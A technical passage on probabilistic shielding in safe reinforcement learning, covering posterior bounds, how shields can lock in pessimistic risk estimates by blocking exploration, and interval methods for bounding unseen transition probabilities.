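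The martingale argument for posterior weights limits how often this happens. With five threat types that are equally likely at first, the probability that the true type's posterior ever falls below 0.01 is at most 0.05. If the planner commits to a type when its posterior reaches 0.95, the probability of committing to a wrong type at a given location is at most 0.25. These limits hold whichever type is true and for any number of updates, provided that the list contains the true type and the observation model is right. A stricter threshold for committing gives more protection.

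### Beliefs about blocked actions

A shield can preserve a mistaken belief by blocking the action that would test it. Suppose the robot has never cut across, and the owner requires 95 per cent posterior probability that the chance of falling per attempt is at most 5 per cent. With the flat Dirichlet prior, the 95 per cent upper limit on that chance is 0.78, so the shield blocks the action. It would allow the action after 57 attempts without a fall, but the robot cannot make those attempts while the action is blocked. With the engineer's prior of (18, 2, 80), the probability that the chance of falling exceeds 5 per cent is only 0.04, so the shield allows the action immediately. If the robot then falls on its first attempt, this probability rises to 0.12 and the shield blocks the action permanently, even if the true chance of falling is below 5 per cent.

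Data can therefore correct excessive optimism, but accidents happen in the process. Excessive pessimism persists, as does optimism about an escape route that the robot rarely uses.

Mitta and colleagues prove that their risk estimates converge to the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, but their shield can prevent those visits. In one of their experiments with the flat prior, every action near an unsafe state seemed too risky, so the agent chose at random and happened to stay where it was. Nothing bad followed, so staying then had the lowest estimated risk, and the agent chose it on every later visit. They accept that a safe learner may never explore some of the state space. This is reasonable when accidents are severe, but the convergence theorem then can't guarantee accurate risk estimates for the actions the shield blocks.

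### When the possible transitions are unknown

Like Brorholt and colleagues, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the planner knows which transitions are possible. If the planner instead uses only the transitions in the log, every estimator gives an unseen accident a probability of zero.

Suppose a model has 100 states, ten of them unsafe, and an action has led to the same safe state in all of 100 attempts. If the planner allows for a transition to every state, the methods give different limits on the chance of reaching an unsafe one:

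- With separate 95 per cent intervals for each transition, the limit is 0.036 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.14 with Hoeffding. The lower limit for the observed state caps the total probability of everything else.
- Linearly updating intervals with a nearly vacuous prior and maximum strength 10 give 0.09, without a coverage guarantee.
- A flat Dirichlet prior gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.08 on the total.
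- The point estimate is 0.09 with prior weight 10 and zero with prior weight 1.

Clopper–Pearson intervals can't prove that a transition is impossible, however long the log. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also consider a planner that knows a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Once the lower limits for the observed next states add up to more than one minus this minimum, any other next state would have a probability below the minimum, so the planner can rule it out. With 100 states, four actions, an overall confidence of 95 per cent and a minimum of 0.01, an action that always leads to the same state needs 1,422 attempts before the planner can rule out all others. A minimum of 0.001 would require about ten times as many attempts, and the planner still has to justify the minimum from something other than the log.
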